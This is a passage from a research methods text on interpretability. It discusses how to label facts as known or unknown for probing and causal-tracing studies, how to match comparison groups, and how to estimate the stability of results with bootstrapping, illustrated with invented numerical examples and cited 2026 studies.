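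Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that model outputs already contain most of what other researchers call hidden knowledge. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, and it always answered yes, although only half of the conclusions were valid. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", which requires no probe training, reached an AUROC of 0.887. Moving the threshold between the two answers raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.989 for the probe and 0.980 for the score difference.

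This is a good reason to compare a probe with the model's output scores as well as with its answers. It is weaker evidence against *Inside-Out*, which already made that comparison. A wrong threshold also can't lower K, because adding the same amount to every candidate's score leaves their order unchanged. The questions tested logic, with all the necessary information in the prompt, so recall may work differently.

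In a second experiment, more relevant to labelling, Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions and tried to predict which were correct. When they labelled correctness by keywords, ten features of the visible text, such as length and format, predicted it as well as a probe did. When they used stricter labels from two language models, the share of conclusions counted as correct fell from 15.7 to 5.5 percent, and for a 4-billion-parameter model the text features beat the probe by 12 to 13 points. Short names contain fewer such clues than whole sentences, but the same baseline would be easy to run on them.

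### Separate prompts for labelling and measurement

When a study compares known with unknown facts, the first precaution is to label the facts with one set of prompts and measure the model on another. Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 questions correctly with half of all possible prompts. With any single prompt it gets about 500 right, and the greedy rule labels those facts known. If the researcher then traces the model on the same prompt, it answers all of the known group correctly and none of the unknown group, so any measurement that depends on the output will probably differ between them. With a new prompt, the model gets about half of each group right, and the difference should disappear because the model knows the two groups equally well.

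Zucchet and colleagues set a good example by randomly choosing, separately for each fact, which wordings to use for labelling and which for measurement. If the split were the same for every fact, a quirk of one set of wordings could affect every result.

Causal tracing requires a correct answer to the prompt it disturbs, and the model may not give one for every fact labelled known. One solution is to report the result twice, first for all facts labelled known and then for only those the model also answered correctly on the measured prompt. If the effect appears only in the second result, it may depend more on the model's success with that prompt than on whether the model generally knows the fact.

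### Matching within relations

The next step is to compare known and unknown facts that are similar in other ways. In the original SliCK study, the two groups had very different mixes of relations, which can itself create a difference in the measured effect. In this invented example, a researcher restores one hidden state and measures how much of the answer's probability returns.

| Relation | Known facts | Mean effect, known | Unknown facts | Mean effect, unknown |
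|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 160 | 0.30 | 40 | 0.28 |
| Birthplace | 40 | 0.12 | 160 | 0.10 |
| Both | 200 | 0.264 | 200 | 0.136 |

Without matching, the effect is nearly twice as large for known facts as for unknown ones, a difference of 0.128. Within each relation, the difference is only 0.02. About 84 percent of the original difference arose because most known facts were about countries, and facts about countries have larger effects whether or not the model knows them.

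The researcher could match the groups by taking 40 known and 40 unknown facts from each relation. The means would be 0.21 and 0.19, but this discards 240 of the 400 facts. Averaging the two within-relation differences gives the same 0.02 and uses all the data. If effects within each cell have a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error is 0.016 with the matched groups and 0.0125 with all the facts. Even the more precise estimate has a 95 percent interval from about −0.005 to 0.045, so the remaining difference could be zero.

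Popularity and answer frequency need the same treatment within each relation. Counts from the training text, like those of Ye and colleagues, are probably a better measure of exposure than page views, but they are available only for models with public training data. To control for answer frequency, the researcher compares known and unknown facts that share a reference answer. If a model always answers "United States", the facts with that answer have no match in the unknown group, so the data can't separate knowledge from a habit of giving one answer.

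When two facts are matched on relation, answer and popularity, one may be labelled known and the other unknown mainly because of luck in sampling. The matched groups may therefore contain more labelling errors than the original ones, so a smaller difference after matching doesn't always mean the original result was wrong.

### Matching on output probability

Output probability is harder to handle because it can be a confound or part of what the researcher wants to study. Known facts may show larger tracing effects only because their answers start with higher probabilities, which noise can lower further. Matching facts on starting probability removes this confound. Researchers can also address it by dividing each effect by the probability that noise removed, as Saynova and colleagues did.

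But knowing a fact normally raises the probability of the right answer. If a middle layer retrieves "Seattle", and this makes "Seattle" probable, then comparing only facts with equal probabilities can remove the effect of the retrieval. Suppose reference answers have probabilities from 0.30 to 0.95 for known facts and from 0 to 0.35 for unknown ones. The groups overlap only between 0.30 and 0.35, so a matched comparison would include only the known facts with the least probable answers and the unknown facts with the most probable ones. Finding no difference between these would be weak evidence about the other facts.

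Matching on the probability of the model's own answer, right or wrong, is usually more informative. It tests whether the hidden states differ between correct answers and equally confident mistakes. This question is narrower than whether they differ between known and unknown facts, so the matched and unmatched results both belong in the paper.

### Repeating the comparison under other rules

A researcher can now relabel the same facts with several rules, such as a correct greedy answer, more than half of the samples correct, and success with every rewording, and repeat the matched comparison for each. The differences will rarely have the same size, because each rule makes different mistakes. Let d be the difference between facts the model really knows and those it doesn't. If a share f of the known group is really unknown, a share g of the unknown group is really known, and mislabelled facts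 behave like the group they belong to, the measured difference is

d × (1 − f − g)

With d = 0.10, a strict rule with f = 0 and g = 0.40 gives a difference of 0.06, and a loose rule with f = 0.30 and g = 0.05 gives 0.065. These results are almost the same, even though the strict rule left known facts in the unknown group and the loose rule put guesses in the known group. If the difference changes sign between rules, the rules are probably selecting different kinds of facts. Labelling errors of this kind are an unlikely explanation unless they affect more than half of the labels.

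Plotting the effect against the rate of correct answers avoids having to choose a cutoff. The rate should come from the labelling prompts and the effect from the measurement prompts, with each relation plotted separately. Noise in the rates can make a sudden jump look like a gradual rise. Suppose the effect jumps when the true rate passes one half. With ten answers per fact, a fact with a true rate of 0.4 will still get at least six correct 17 percent of the time, which puts it on the wrong side of the jump.

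The score used to judge a probe should also stay comparable when the labelling rule changes the size of the groups. If a detector of wrong answers guesses at random, its area under the precision–recall curve is about 0.05 when 5 percent of answers are wrong and about 0.5 when half are, while its AUROC is 0.5 in both cases. Hron and colleagues used the area under the precision–recall curve to measure their detectors, although they describe it as independent of how common errors are. They found that errors were harder to detect in larger models, but some of this apparent difficulty may come from the larger models' lower error rates.

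### How far results move under resampling

The final result should come with an interval that reflects uncertainty in both the labels and the measurements. A bootstrap provides one by repeatedly resampling the facts with replacement and rerunning the analysis on each sample. The researcher should resample whole facts, with all their prompts, because prompts about the same fact tend to give similar results. Villuri and colleagues did the equivalent with logic problems, resampling 30 argument structures instead of the individual questions built on them.

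For the labels, each repetition should draw new answers, relabel the facts and match the groups again. Drawing labelling prompts with replacement can distort the labels if the rule requires every answer, or at least one, to be correct. Ten draws from ten prompts include only about 6.5 different prompts on average, which makes the every-answer rule easier to pass and the one-answer rule harder. Labelling the facts twice, with two separate sets of ten prompts, avoids this.

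In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much interpretability results vary. They studied circuits, the small sets of connections that seem to produce a behaviour, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were identifying a person mentioned in the prompt, making a verb agree with its subject, and giving a year later than the one in the prompt.

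In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a single connection's effect across prompts was about half the mean, so an average over 100 prompts would have a standard error of about 5 percent of the mean. For the fast approximations that researchers commonly use on larger models, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, which would put the standard error above 10 percent.

The circuits were less stable than these averages suggest. Across the models and tasks, circuits from two bootstrap samples had an average overlap of 0.56, so two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14. The overlap was 0.79 with newly generated datasets and 0.80 with reworded prompts. Surprisingly, new data changed the circuits less than resampling did, although a bootstrap is supposed to imitate drawing new data. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average bootstrap overlap of 0.8, from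 at least 100 resamples, as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

The choice of method mattered even more. For the task with years, two variants of one method gave the tuned Llama model circuits of 10 and 28 connections. The circuits shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086, but failed to reproduce the full model's output at similar rates, 20 and 19 percent. In GPT-2 small, the circuits also changed with the amount of noise added to the input. Causal tracing depends on such noise too, so a check should include more than one noise level.

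None of these tasks involves recalling facts, and an average tracing effect may be more stable than a circuit. A circuit includes a connection only if its score passes a threshold, so a small change in the average score can add or remove the connection. Averaging the effects over a fixed set of facts requires no threshold, but comparing known with unknown facts introduces one through the label, and facts close to that threshold can change groups from one resample to the next.
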